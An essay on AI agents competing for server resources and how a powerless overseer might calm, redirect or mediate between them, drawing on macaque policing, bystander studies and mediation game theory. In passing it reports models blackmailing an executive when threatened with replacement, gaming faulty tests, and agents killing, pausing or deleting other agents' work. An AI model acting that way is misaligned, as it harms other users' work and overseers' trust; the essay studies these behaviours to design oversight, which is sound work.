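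No other animal took over the policing. The remaining macaques kept pacifying about as much as before, with friendly approaches making up 19% of their interventions, compared with 20% earlier. This is the most direct evidence that ordinary peacemakers don't automatically replace strong ones. But because the macaques didn't pacify more, the experiment can't show how much additional pacifying would have helped.

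The three males were dominant as well as peacemakers, so their absence could have caused trouble in other ways. Flack and colleagues looked for a struggle over rank and found none. Victims did not fight back more often, and subordinates started fewer attacks on their superiors. Permanently removing a sick, low-ranking female did not have the same effects either, although this was only one animal.

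### Rank and acceptance among chimpanzees

Chimpanzee policing also depends on rank. In *Impartial Third-Party Interventions in Captive Chimpanzees*, Rudolf von Rohr, Koski and colleagues (2012) observed a group of 11 at a zoo in Gossau, Switzerland. Keepers had just introduced three new females, and a younger male was displacing the leader. Only these two males policed. They stepped into 69 of 438 conflicts, stopped 60 of them, and drew aggression only once.

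In 31 of the 69 cases, the male did nothing but walk up to the fight. The researchers think this works only if all the fighters see him as more powerful than themselves. An overseer without power should not expect the same effect from announcing that it is watching.

Rank was not enough either. Two of the new females were large and soon ranked high, yet they never policed. The group may not have fully accepted them, or they may not have cared enough about a group they had just joined. Their pregnancies, and later their infants, could also have kept them out of fights. High-ranking females did police in other zoos, so sex can't explain the difference. Agents on a server may likewise not accept an overseer that an operator has just added, even if what it says is useful.

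### Bystanders in the street

The evidence from human bystanders, who usually have no authority over the people they try to calm, seems more encouraging. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security-camera recordings of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander stepped in during 90.9% of them. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and 3.76 intervened. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds of somebody stepping in by 1.1, so ten more would multiply them by about 2.6.

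A person is less likely to help when others are present, which psychologists call the bystander effect. A group can still be more likely than a lone witness to provide at least one helper. If a lone witness helps half the time and each of ten witnesses helps only a fifth of the time, at least one of the ten helps in 89% of cases, as long as they decide independently.

Levine, Taylor and Best (2011) had earlier coded the behaviour of 228 bystanders in 42 recordings and found that several people who tried to calm a conflict together were more successful than one person alone. Part of the reason may be that people are readier to join in once a fight is already cooling down.

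These studies provide only limited support for relying on third parties without enforcement power. Philpot and colleagues counted attempts to help but didn't measure whether they worked. The attempts ranged from calming gestures to blocking, holding or pulling away an aggressor. Four people can physically hold back one attacker, but overseers that can only speak can't combine their strength this way. They can still add information and offers, and may persuade an agent that it has misread the situation.

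### The risk of stepping in

Approaching a fight exposes a macaque to attack. Flack and colleagues counted 37 aggressive responses to 447 policing interventions (8%) and 164 to 1,135 interventions for or against one side (14%). Severe bites caused injuries in four cases in all. The most powerful male received no aggression in any of his 104 policing interventions. In CCTV footage from different countries, human bystanders who intervened faced a low risk of being victimized (Liebst, Philpot and colleagues, 2020, *Cross-National CCTV Footage Shows Low Victimization Risk for Bystander Interveners*).

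The danger that may keep weak animals from policing is much smaller for an overseer. Agent B might close the overseer's program, flood it with messages or feed it false information, but an operator can restart it on another machine. However, power also made macaques more successful at policing, and restarting an overseer doesn't give it that advantage.

The greater risk may fall on agent A. If the overseer tells B that A is about to reserve the processor for a week, B has a reason to seize it at once. A message that looks harmless to the overseer can also reveal which program B would have to close to do so. The overseer should therefore consider what B could do with information before passing it on.

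### When to stay out

Most interventions by macaques other than the police did not help. In the ordinary hours of the removal experiment, these 45 animals reduced or ended aggression in 28% of their interventions on average, made it worse in 27%, and had no effect in 45%. Half of these interventions were aggressive, so we can conclude little from these figures about friendly ones alone. Other species behave differently. Tonkean macaques, for example, are known for peaceful interventions.

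Differences in power seem to affect whether intervention helps. Flack, de Waal and Krakauer note that even high-ranking rhesus and long-tailed macaques often make fights worse when they intervene. They suggest that fighters in these species are less willing to yield because power is spread more evenly. Interventions may not have to be impartial to help. Beisner and McCowan (2013) argue in *Policing in Nonhuman Primates* that some interventions that take sides keep rhesus groups stable. A server where similar agents have similar permissions is probably more like a rhesus or long-tailed group than like the pigtailed group with its three dominant males.

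An overseer should generally stay out if A and B are already exchanging workable offers, or if it knows nothing useful that B doesn't. Even the chimpanzees at Gossau, which policed conflicts unusually often, left 84% of them alone. The case for stepping in is strongest if a clash is about to destroy work or draw in other agents, provided a failed attempt would leave the parties no worse off.

### When to step in

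The contagion model gives two reasons to act early. Pacifiers can only help before a fight, and police can lose control once several fights are happening at once. The size of a macaque fight is hard to predict. Neuroscience News reports that most fights in the group involved two or three animals, but some grew to 30 of the 48 adults.

With AI agents, there is a further reason to step in early that doesn't apply to monkeys. A macaque fight lasts long enough for somebody to arrive in the middle of it, but agent B can close agent A's program with a single command, leaving nothing to interrupt. The best time for the overseer to step in is therefore after B first fails to get memory and before it issues its first command against A's program. If B has asked the system which program is using the memory, the overseer should already have an idle chip or a time slot to suggest.

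In a longer feud, where A and B keep closing each other's jobs, the overseer has more time and can step in after any round. It may help to wait until neither job is running and neither agent would lose work by pausing. Operators can also prepare for periods when trouble is likely. At the zoo in Arnhem, chimpanzees policed 2.7% of conflicts while the hierarchy was unstable and 0.8% while it was stable. On a server, the comparable periods might be when new agents arrive, owners change priorities or a machine fails.

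An overseer of AI agents has to respond to events in the logs, such as a failed memory request, instead of checking on a timetable. DeDeo, Krakauer and Flack (2011), in *Evidence of strategic periodicities in collective conflict dynamics*, found that policing macaques had a characteristic rhythm of about an hour, but an overseer that checked hourly would miss nearly everything on a busy server.

### How many overseers

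If weak third parties make up for their weakness, they probably do so through numbers. Suppose one overseer has a 30% chance of noticing a clash in time and suggesting something B accepts. With four overseers that succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. If all four are copies that always notice the same things and suggest the same solution, the chance is still 30%. If they behave like copies in half of all clashes and independently in the other half, it is 53%.

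Copies of one model are probably closer to the second case, because Mori and Johnson's agents often made the same choice at the same time. That experiment didn't study overseers, but it suggests that four copies could easily overlook the same lock file. They could also send B the same bad suggestion, which B may mistake for agreement among four independent observers.

An operator can make overseers more independent by using models from different developers and giving them different evidence. For example, one might read the logs, another might test whether A's service still responds, and a third might ask the owners about their deadlines. Different evidence may matter more than different instructions, because an overseer can't notice what its sources leave out.

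Several overseers also need to agree on who will speak. In one version of the model by Krakauer and colleagues, a policer that meets another policer stops policing, and the group can then fall into permanent violence because each relies on the others. If too many overseers step in, an agent in the conflict may receive four incompatible proposals at once and ignore them all. A simple solution is to make one overseer responsible for each clash and have another take over if it doesn't respond within a few seconds. The rest keep watching and pass on what they find.

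Even a well-organised group of overseers should expect to reduce conflict without eliminating it. In the example, 20 pacifiers among 100 animals reduced the number of fighters from 87 to 53, which would be a large benefit but would still leave many animals fighting. The abstract of *Collective memory in primate conflict implied by temporal scaling collapse* also recommends a strategy that allows some conflict but contains it. On a server, A and B might still compete for the processor every day, but lose less work and rarely draw in a third agent.

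## Redirecting the aggressor

To redirect agent B, the overseer has to contact it before it issues its first command against agent A's program, and either calm it or suggest another way to do its task. A useful message might read, "The processor you want is serving live users. The one on machine 4 is idle, has 80 gigabytes free and can read the same files."

Redirecting the aggressor requires less of everyone than negotiating a deal, and the overseer doesn't have to work out who has the better claim. Most of the direct evidence that redirection works comes from one species of monkey and a laboratory game with people.

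### Friendly interruptions among Tonkean macaques

Friendly interventions in fights are extremely rare in most primate species. Tonkean macaques are an exception, according to a study of a semi-free-ranging group, *Aggressive and Peaceful Interventions in Conflicts in Tonkean Macaques* (Petit and Thierry, 1994). Interveners mostly approached the animal that had started the conflict, usually the dominant one of the two. They smacked their lips at it, clasped it, mounted it or began to play, and these gestures stopped attacks. The intervener and the aggressor often groomed afterwards. Petit and Thierry concluded that a peaceful intervention protects the victim while keeping the intervener on good terms with the attacker.

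The peaceful interveners usually outranked both fighters, so their success may not carry over to an overseer without power. An embrace from a stronger animal may also work as a warning, and the attackers may have responded more to rank than to friendliness. Or perhaps only high-ranking animals dare to come so close to a fight, and the gesture would work for anyone who made it. That would be more encouraging for an overseer, which risks little by approaching. The pigtailed macaques in the previous section slightly support this second explanation, because power was not significantly linked to successful pacifying among them, but they are a different species and the result was close to significant.

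Tonkean macaques may also be unusually easy to calm. Their aggression is usually mild, victims often protest or hit back, and most conflicts end in reconciliation (De Marco, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2010, *Conflicts induce affiliative interactions among bystanders in a tolerant species of macaque*).

### Calming an aggressor after the fight

Monkeys groom and embrace all day, so a friendly contact after a fight may have nothing to do with the fight. Primatologists deal with this by comparing the minutes after a conflict with a matched control period. Pallante, Stanyon and Palagi (2018), in *Calming an Aggressor Through Spontaneous Post-Conflict Triadic Contacts*, applied the method to Tonkean macaques at a zoo in Thoiry, France:

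1. When a fight between two animals ended, an observer followed the aggressor for five minutes.
2. The next day, at about the same time, the observer watched the same animal for another five minutes. It must not have fought in the five minutes before, and its former opponent and other animals had to be within 15 metres.
3. The researchers noted when a bystander first made friendly contact in each period. They called the pair of periods "attracted" if contact came sooner after the fight or only then, "dispersed" if the reverse was true, and "neutral" otherwise.
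4. They subtracted the dispersed pairs from the attracted ones and divided by the number of all pairs.

With 9 attracted, 3 dispersed and 8 neutral pairs, for example, the result would be 6/20, or 30%. A result near zero would mean that bystanders come no sooner after a fight than they do on an ordinary day.

The researchers collected 488 pairs from 54 aggressors and counted only contacts that the bystander started. Contact was more common than usual only in the first minute after a fight, and it was more likely if the opponents had not reconciled. They measured agitation by counting how often aggressors yawned, shook objects, scratched and groomed themselves.

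| After the fight | Signs of agitation | New attacks on the victim | New attacks on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| No friendly contact | Above normal for three minutes | No more than normal | Above normal for two minutes |
| Friendly contact | No significant difference from normal | None in five minutes | None in five minutes |

Aggressors that nobody approached turned on other members of the group, while their original victims were in no more danger than usual. So approaching the aggressors seems to have protected mainly the bystanders.

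The friendly contact may not have caused the calm, though. Bystanders tended to approach low-ranking aggressors, which may have been less likely to attack again anyway. They could also have waited for signs that an aggressor was settling down. The comparison of agitation after friendly contact included only 15 animals, too few to rule out a modest rise in agitation.

Even in this species, bystanders don't reliably make contact with the fighters. De Marco and colleagues used the same method to follow bystanders after 200 conflicts in two other groups. In the Italian group, bystanders made contact with one of the opponents sooner after a conflict than on control days. The average bystander there had 3.3 attracted pairs and 1.0 dispersed pairs out of ten. In the French group, the figures were 1.9 and 1.7, which is no real difference. In both groups, bystanders made contact with each other more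 reliably than with the fighters.

Bystanders do not necessarily intend to calm anyone. Puga-Gonzalez, Butovskaya and colleagues (2014), in *Empathy versus Parsimony in Understanding Post-Conflict Affiliation in Monkeys*, simulated monkeys that stay close together, fight if they are likely to win, and otherwise sometimes groom, especially when anxious. Simulated aggressors received friendly contact after fights at a rate similar to that of real Tonkean macaques. The effect disappeared when the simulated monkeys picked partners at random, or when a nearby fight no longer prompted them to act. A real bystander may likewise groom the aggressor because the aggressor is nearby. This is a reason not to infer sympathy from the behaviour, but it leaves open whether the grooming calms the aggressor, which is what an overseer needs to know.

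### A peacemaker's message

AI agents have no obvious equivalent of grooming, but they can send messages. Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2017), in *Third-party manipulation of conflict*, tested whether a third party can reduce conflict with a one-word public message. In their game, played by 200 people in Mexico City, two players each chose a hawkish or a dovish action. Two doves earned 95 points each, and a dove facing a hawk earned 10. A hawk earned 95 against another hawk and 105 against a dove, in both cases minus a cost that only that player knew. The computer drew each player's cost at random between 0 and 95.

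Suppose that a player expects the other to be dovish with probability q. The average earnings are then:

- Hawkish: 95 + 10q − c
- Dovish: 10 + 85q

A player does better by being hawkish if c is below 85 − 75q. When q is 0.5, the limit is 47.5, so half the players should be hawkish. If a message raises q to 0.8, the limit drops to 25 and only about 26% should be. A message can therefore change what players do without changing any payoff, as long as each player expects the other to follow its suggestion.

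In some sessions, a third player sent both players a message naming one of the two actions, hawkish or dovish. This third player was either a peacemaker, who earned the most when both players were dovish, or a provocateur, who profited from conflict. Players were hawkish 36.4% of the time on their own, 18.5% with a peacemaker and 33.8% with a provocateur. The provocateur made little difference overall because about half of its messages were dovish.

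The content of the message mattered much more than who sent it. After adjusting for the players' costs, Evdokimov and Garfagnini estimated these rates of hawkish play:

| | From a peacemaker | From a provocateur |
|---|---|---|
| After a dovish message | 15.0% | 23.2% |
| After a hawkish message | 57.3% | 46.1% |
| With no third party | 35.9% | 35.9% |

The gap between 15.0% and 23.2% was not statistically significant. Evdokimov and Garfagnini think the message worked as a focal point, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for an option that people choose because each expects the others to choose it.

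Experience may weaken the effect. People who had already played 13 rounds without a third party made hawkish choices 29.1% of the time after a peacemaker's dovish message and 30.0% of the time after a hawkish one. The second figure is based on few decisions because peacemakers rarely sent hawkish messages. The provocateur's messages, however, still influenced these players. A and B may likewise pay less attention to a new overseer if they have clashed many times before.

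A more serious limit is that this game rewards most players for matching each other, whereas in the processor example B gains by seizing the processor no matter what it expects A to do. In a single clash with those payoffs, a suggestion alone gives B no reason to hold back.

### Which explanation could apply to AI agents

These studies suggest that redirection could work by lowering the aggressor's arousal, offering it something better to do, or giving both sides a common point to coordinate on.

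**Lowering arousal.** Language models have internal states that play a role partly similar to that of physical arousal in people. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to words such as "calm" and "desperate". An early version of the model, placed in a fictional company that was about to replace it, blackmailed an executive in 22% of runs. Artificially strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised that rate, and strengthening the "calm" pattern lowered it. Both changes had the same effects on cheating in impossible programming tasks.

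An overseer can't adjust B's internal patterns this way, and the experiments didn't test whether a soothing message has the same effect. The patterns mostly reflect what the model is writing at that moment, so any calm might not last. Desperation can also drive cheating while the model's written reasoning looks composed, so B's messages may not reveal it. In one programming task, the "desperate" pattern grew as the model kept failing and subsided once a cheating solution passed the tests. Kind words from an AI mediator may help an angry person, but B would probably benefit more from a way to get its job running.

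The best evidence for offering an aggressor something better to do comes from *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026), which tested eight models on programming problems with faulty automatic tests. Because a correct solution could fail, agents had an incentive to alter the tests or write the expected answers into their code. Some agents also had a tool for reporting the fault to an independent authority, a written policy against cheating, or both.

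| What the agent had | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Policy | 9.7% |
| Both | 5.3% |

Agents filed 154 reports, and in 152 of those runs they did not cheat. They solved about as many problems with the tool and policy as without them. In an earlier experiment by Gomez, a reporting route cut the rate of harmful actions in a blackmail scenario from 38.73% to 1.21% across ten models.

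Having another option was not enough by itself. Without a policy, agents used the reporting tool in only 16.4% of runs, and one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, cheated more often with the tool alone than with neither the tool nor a policy. The instructions also told agents that reporting was always preferable to gaming the tests, so some of the improvement may come from that advice. Each agent worked alone, with no rival to displace, but the situation resembles B's in that an agent can't finish its task properly and has an improper shortcut available.

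**Giving both sides a common point.** Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had pairs of small language models play four kinds of games for ten rounds. In half of the 19,200 pairings, each agent sent the other one non-binding sentence before every round. Agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. With messages, the share of rounds in which both agents chose the cooperative action rose by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game.

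One of the games was a Prisoner's Dilemma, which has the same structure as the processor payoffs. Language models may therefore follow a suggestion even when it gives them no reason to. But the models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and much of the improvement came from two that otherwise switched back and forth almost every round. The messages also came from the players themselves, not from an overseer. An overseer's suggestion should be most useful when A and B both gain by matching, for instance if each would stop closing the other's jobs if the other stopped too.

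Few experiments have tested whether a third agent's message can redirect an agent that is about to harm another's work. Most tests of institutions among language-model agents, as surveyed in *Guardrails Between Agents*, concern contracts, sanctions, or mediators that can do more than send messages. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) reports that agents can significantly influence each other, but through threats as well as persuasion.

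Two other experiments did include a third party. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents reviewed a conversation in which a supervising agent insulted its subordinate. One running on Grok stepped in because it thought "a brief redirect is needed", while one running on GPT-5.5 let the conversation continue because the subordinate was coping. The experiment measured whether agents were willing to step in, but not whether doing so helped. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), mediation succeeded in 55% of simulated resource disputes under the standard settings, in 90% when the disputants took a collaborating approach, and in 1% when they took a competing one. If B is instructed to win, even a well-chosen message may achieve very little.

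### What to offer agent B

Suppose the overseer's suggestion would delay B's job by d hours, closing A's program would deprive A's users of L hours of service, and B counts each of those hours as w hours of its own. B takes the suggestion if d is less than w × L. If w is 0.1 and L is 20, B will accept a delay of less than two hours. It would move to another machine if that took ten minutes, but it would not wait nine hours for a night slot.

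The overseer can reduce d by finding a better alternative, and it can correct B's estimate of L by telling B how many people use A's service. It has little control over w. Asking B to be considerate is an attempt to raise w, which may be why the protective instruction in *ClashBench* prevented so few takeovers.

| Suggestion | What the overseer should check first | What it costs B |
|---|---|---|
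| A free processor elsewhere | B's login works there and B can reach its data | Time to move |
| A later slot | A's traffic has reliably dropped at that hour | Delay |
| A smaller job | B can fit in the memory A leaves free | Slower training |
| A question to B's user | The user is likely to answer before the deadline | Waiting for a reply |

B can easily overlook the option of running a smaller job because its user asked for a particular one. A leaves 20 of the 80 gigabytes free, and B needs 40. Some of that memory holds the model, and the rest grows with the batch size, the number of training examples B processes at once. If the model takes 12 gigabytes and the batch takes 28, cutting the batch to a quarter brings the total to 19. B can add up the results of four small batches before each update, which gives nearly the same training at a lower speed.

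If none of these works, the overseer can suggest that B ask its user what to do. Agents seldom wait for an answer on their own, and Xie and colleagues found that a request to protect existing work increased how often they left the decision to the user by only 4.87 percentage points. The overseer can make asking easier by drafting the question and including the name of A's owner, the likely damage and the remaining options.

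The overseer should be careful about proposing a milder form of harm as a compromise. In one of Xie and colleagues' cases, an agent suspended another task's processes to free up computing power, while the same model in a different harness only lowered their priority. This suggests that an agent's choice of method isn't fixed and that a suggestion might change it. But another agent called pausing the incumbent's work "less destructive" and then paused it. If the overseer tells B that pausing A is better than closing it, B may treat that as permission to pause A.

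The overseer's speed also matters. *ProMediate* (2025) tests AI mediators in simulated negotiations, where the other participants skip their turn whenever the mediator speaks. Agents on a server don't wait like this, so B can issue its command while the overseer is still writing a message.

### When redirection fails

B may come back if the other processor is too slow or lacks the right software, or if A is still busy when the night slot arrives. The overseer should check that B's job is running in its new place and have another suggestion ready in case it isn't.

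B may also harm somebody else. The macaques at Thoiry did this when nobody calmed them, but on a server the overseer's advice could be the cause. If the overseer sends B to a machine with a free processor and a full disk, B may delete files to make room. Xie and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs out of space while installing a package and clears a folder containing another agent's finished download. Telling three waiting agents about the same idle processor also creates a new collision, so the overseer should give each agent a different suggestion or assign them turns.

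Over time, B could learn that aggression leads to offers. Suppose an agent gets a free hour of computing 20% of the time if it waits quietly, and 80% of the time if it starts to close somebody's program. Each threat then gains the agent 0.6 hours on average. The macaque evidence can't show how serious this problem is, because Pallante and colleagues followed aggressors for only five minutes, too short to see whether animals groomed after an attack go on to attack more often. An agent that forgets everything between tasks can't learn this itself, but one that keeps notes or reads old logs can. The overseer can remove the incentive by making its offer when a request for memory first fails, before anyone has made a threat, and by serving agents in the order they asked.

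## Brokering when each side hides its strength

Sometimes there is no idle processor to suggest, and agents A and B have to divide the one they both want. A broker then needs to find a division that each prefers to fighting, which depends on how well each would do in a fight. Each agent's strength is private information, and both have a reason to exaggerate it. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) proves that, in its model, a broker with no force, no resources and no knowledge of either side's strength can prevent exactly as many conflicts as an arbitrator with the power to enforce a settlement.

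The model deals with wars between states, which recognise no higher authority, and shows what a mediator can achieve by meeting each side separately. Mediators took part in 46% of international crises between 1990 and 2001, and many of them use this method, known as shuttle diplomacy. Henry Kissinger made it popular in the Middle East in the early 1970s.

### Two sides, each strong or weak

Two sides have to divide a surplus of 1. Each is either strong or weak, and knows only its own type. If they fight, the surplus shrinks. If they are the same type, they share what remains. Otherwise, the strong side gets most of it.

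For A and B, the surplus might be ten hours of processor time tonight. A strong agent has a watchdog, a program that restarts its job within seconds whenever another agent closes it. A weak agent has to notice the failure and start again. Suppose that half of all agents are strong, that a fight wastes two of the ten hours, and that a strong agent gets 80% of the rest against a weak one. As shares of the original surplus, a fight then brings:

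| | Against a strong side | Against a weak side |
|---|---|---|
| A strong side gets | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| A weak side gets | 0.16 | 0.40 |

Every fight destroys 0.2, so both sides would always prefer some division to fighting, but the mediator has difficulty finding it. If it always proposes an equal split, a strong side will refuse, because it expects 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.52 from fighting. Both sides accept only when both are weak, so 75% of disputes end in conflict.

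A mediator that asks no questions can do a little better by always favouring the same side. If it proposes 0.64 for A and 0.36 for B, A accepts whether it is weak or strong, because it can't get more by fighting. B accepts if it is weak, because it expects only 0.28 from fighting, and refuses if it is strong. The rate of conflict falls to 50%, the lowest possible without learning anything about either side, but B has good reason to resent the arrangement.

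### Why a weak side would admit it

Now suppose that the mediator asks each side in private whether it is strong or weak, and that both sides know what it will do with the answers:

1. If both say they are weak, it proposes an equal split.
2. If one says it is strong and the other weak, it proposes 0.64 for the strong side and 0.36 for the weak one.
3. If both say they are strong, it proposes an equal split 18% of the time. Otherwise it withdraws, and they fight.

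This can be called the revealing rule, because each side can work out the other's answer from the proposal. If both sides answer truthfully, neither gains by refusing the proposal. When a strong side faces a weak one, the strong side gets 0.64, the same as it would get by refusing, and the weak side gets 0.36 instead of 0.16. Equals each get 0.50 instead of 0.40.

A weak side that lies gets more if its opponent is weak, but risks a fight it will probably lose if its opponent is strong. On average it earns:

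- By telling the truth: 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.43
- By claiming to be strong: 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × (0.18 × 0.50 + 0.82 × 0.16) = 0.43

The two are equal, so a weak side gains nothing by lying, but it would gain if the mediator withdrew any less often. A strong side has no reason to lie either. It could pretend to be weak and then reject whatever the mediator proposed, but that would get it 0.52, less than the 0.53 it gets by being honest. Fights now happen only when both sides are strong, which is the case in a quarter of disputes. Of those, 82% end in a fight, or about 21% of all disputes.

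### Hiding weakness from the strong

A weak side is tempted to lie because it could get 0.64. If that amount were smaller, the mediator could withdraw less often. An arbitrator can reduce it by imposing a split of about 0.60 for a strong side and 0.40 for a weak one. A mediator can't, because a strong side offered 0.60 would know its opponent was weak and fight for 0.64.

Hörner and colleagues found a way around this. When one side is strong and the other weak, the mediator proposes an equal split 31% of the time and the 0.64 to 0.36 division otherwise. When both are strong, it proposes an equal split 43% of the time and withdraws otherwise. This can be called the blurring rule, because a strong side that receives an equal split can't tell whether its opponent is strong or weak.

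Of 98 disputes in which A is strong, B is weak in 49 and strong in 49. A is offered an equal split in 15 of the disputes where B is weak and 21 of those where B is strong. So B is weak in 15 of the 36 disputes in which A sees this proposal, and fighting would bring A an average of 15/36 × 0.64 + 21/36 × 0.40 = 0.50. The proposal also gives A 0.50, so A has no reason to refuse.

Against a weak opponent, a strong side now averages 0.69 × 0.64 + 0.31 × 0.50, or about 0.60, the same as under the arbitrator. A weak side earns about 0.45 whether it tells the truth or lies. Two strong sides fight 57% of the time instead of 82%, and conflict falls to 1 in 7 disputes overall.

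| What the third party does | Disputes that end in conflict |
|---|---|
| Proposes an equal split to everyone | 75% |
| Always proposes 0.64 for the same side | 50% |
| Asks both sides and follows the revealing rule | 21% |
| Asks both sides in private and follows the blurring rule | 14% |
| Enforces its decision on sides that agree to arbitration | 14% |

The arbitrator does no better because it also has to keep weak sides from lying and offer strong sides enough to make them take part, since they are free to stay away. A scheduler that could impose a division on both agents would have no conflicts. The result therefore applies to disputants that nobody can force to take part, such as states or agents with different owners.

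For other numbers, the outcome depends on two ratios. The first, λ, is the odds that a side is strong. The second, γ, is what a strong side gains by fighting a weak one instead of accepting an equal split, divided by what it loses by fighting another strong one. Here λ is 1 and γ is 0.14/0.10, or 1.4. If λ is between γ/2 and γ, the best achievable chance of peace is (γ + 1) / ((γ − λ + 1)(λ + 1)), which here is 2.4/2.8, or 6 in 7.

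### When confidentiality makes a difference

A and B could follow the revealing rule without a private meeting by announcing their strengths to each other and letting a public lottery decide whether two strong sides get a chance to settle. According to Hörner and colleagues, such open talks can do no better than the same 21%. A mediator that keeps secrets is needed only to get from 21% to 14%. The two sides couldn't reach 14% in one round of talks by sometimes lying at random, but the proof doesn't rule out that much longer conversations might help.

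With the fight payoffs used here, confidentiality reduces conflict only if between 41% and 58% of sides are strong. If a third are strong, the lowest possible conflict rate is 24% with or without confidentiality. This is higher than 14% even though there are fewer strong sides, because a weak side that claims to be strong is more likely to meet a weak opponent and profit, so the mediator has to withdraw more often. Above 58%, strong opponents are so common that even a strong side accepts an equal split without the mediator asking any questions.

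Whether a broker helps also depends on what each side hides. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, found that a go-between achieves nothing that the disputants couldn't achieve by talking directly. In their model, each side hides its cost of fighting, while in the model by Hörner and colleagues it hides its strength. B's strength affects what A would win, so uncertainty about it can make A cautious, but uncertainty about B's cost gives A no reason to settle because that cost doesn't change what A would win. On the server, a watchdog affects an agent's strength, while a deadline affects its cost of fighting. An overseer should expect more from confidential brokering when the agents are unsure who would win than when they are unsure about each other's cost of fighting.

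Dai and Merotto (2026), in *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, found a similar divide among firms that compete on price and report privately to an uninformed mediator, which recommends prices to them. If the firms hide their production costs, no mediator can give them a reason to make honest, useful reports. If they hide the demand for their products, a mediator can, as long as the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average. The mediator in effect rewards honesty with information, since a firm that reports low demand sometimes learns that its rivals did too. In exchange, the firm faces lower prices from those rivals, which hurt its sales. An overseer without money could perhaps reward honesty in the same way.

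All of these models assume that each side knows its own position. In *Shuttle Diplomacy*, Gottardi and Mezzetti (2024) instead let the mediator help each party gradually and privately discover what a settlement is worth to it. In their model, going back and forth between the parties always leads to an efficient settlement, which a one-off procedure can't guarantee. This could matter for an agent that has never measured the minimum memory it needs.

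### Why the mediator must be willing to withdraw

Both rules depend on the mediator's promise to let some disputes end in a fight, which is hard to keep. Once both sides have said they are strong, the mediator has good reason to think an equal split would suit them, since each would get 0.50 instead of the 0.40 it would get by fighting. But if the mediator always proposed the split, a weak side that lied under the blurring rule would earn 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.55, compared with 0.45 for an honest weak side. Every side would then claim to be strong, and the mediator would learn nothing by asking.

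Hörner and colleagues conclude that a mediator may be no more effective than direct talks if it can't commit to leaving some disputes unsettled. In their model, no arbitration scheme works at all without this commitment. If an arbitrator split every dispute equally when both sides claimed to be strong, a strong side would get 0.50 from arbitration and 0.52 from fighting, so it would refuse to take part.

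Human mediators can build a reputation for walking away. An overseer could publish its rule and let a separate program run the lottery, so that neither agent could persuade the overseer to make one more proposal. The overseer's operator would also have to leave the rule unchanged, even while two agents wreck each other's work and the overseer does nothing.

### Testing the mediator on people

Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested the model on 144 people, mostly students, at Columbia University. Pairs of players divided 100 points. If they fought, only 70 points remained. A strong player got all 70 against a weak one, and players of equal strength got 35 each. Each player had a one in two chance of being strong in six of the 12 sessions and a one in three chance in the other six. The players changed partners and drew new strengths every round.

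Each person played 20 rounds with direct messages, 20 with a computer as mediator and 20 with another participant as mediator. The computer followed the best rule from the theory, and a screen in the room displayed it throughout. When strong and weak players were equally common, the rule was:

- Two weak players: 50 points each.
- One strong and one weak: 70 to 30 with probability 5/8, otherwise 50 each.
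- Two strong players: 50 each with probability 1/2, otherwise the computer withdraws.

When only a third of the players were strong, the best rule used no blurring. For a strong and a weak player, the computer proposed a 70 to 30 split three-quarters of the time and withdrew otherwise. It always withdrew when both players were strong.

| Share of strong players | Form of communication | Weak players who admitted it | Disputes settled peacefully |
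|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Direct messages | 31% | 57% |
| | Human mediator | 38% | 50% |
| | Computer mediator | 57% | 55% |
| | Computer mediator, in theory | 100% | 87.5% |
| A third | Direct messages | 30% | 49% |
| | Human mediator | 49% | 40% |
| | Computer mediator | 64% | 46% |
| | Computer mediator, in theory | 100% | 78% |

Weak players were about twice as likely to tell the truth to the computer as to their opponent. Yet peace was no more frequent with the computer than with direct messages, and significantly less frequent with a human mediator. The human mediators could make up their own rules and had no reputation to protect. When half the players were strong, the human mediators withdrew from 36% of disputes between two self-declared strong players, while the computer withdrew from 50%. The human mediators earned 60 points for a settlement, 40 for withdrawing and 20 for a rejected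 proposal, so they had some incentive to give up on hopeless cases.

### Why honesty did not bring peace

Many weak players still claimed to be strong, so the computer withdrew more often than it would have if everyone had been honest. The more surprising cause was that, when half the players were strong, strong players who had told the truth refused more than a third of the equal splits they were offered.

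Those refusals made sense. In the worked example, a strong side gets 0.50 by accepting an equal split and expects 0.50 from fighting. If one weak side in a hundred lies, a strong side offered an equal split is slightly more likely to face a weak opponent, and the expected value of fighting rises to 0.5002. A strong side that strictly follows expected value then refuses every equal split. Other strong sides do the same, so only weak opponents still accept, which makes refusing even more attractive. The conflict rate rises from 14% to about 41%, almost twice the rate under the revealing rule.

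Casella and colleagues proved that this jump occurs whenever the best rule relies on blurring. They also showed that honesty alone can't rule it out. Even if nobody lies, each strong side may refuse equal splits because it expects other strong sides to refuse them. No strong side then gains by being the first to accept.

When strong, players accepted just under 60% of the equal splits proposed to them, although they would have done slightly better to refuse because so many weak players were lying. In the same sessions, 93% of players when strong, and 64% when weak, lost less than 5% of their potential earnings to mistakes. These small losses help explain why such mistakes persist even though they cause many fights.

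When only a third of the players were strong, a different kind of lie caused the trouble. Strong players often said they were weak and then rejected the 50 or 30 points proposed to them. They lost nothing by doing this, because they could take 70 from a weak opponent either by force or by agreement, but it prevented settlements that the computer would otherwise have arranged. Casella and colleagues suggest that some players may have wanted to decide for themselves whether to fight.

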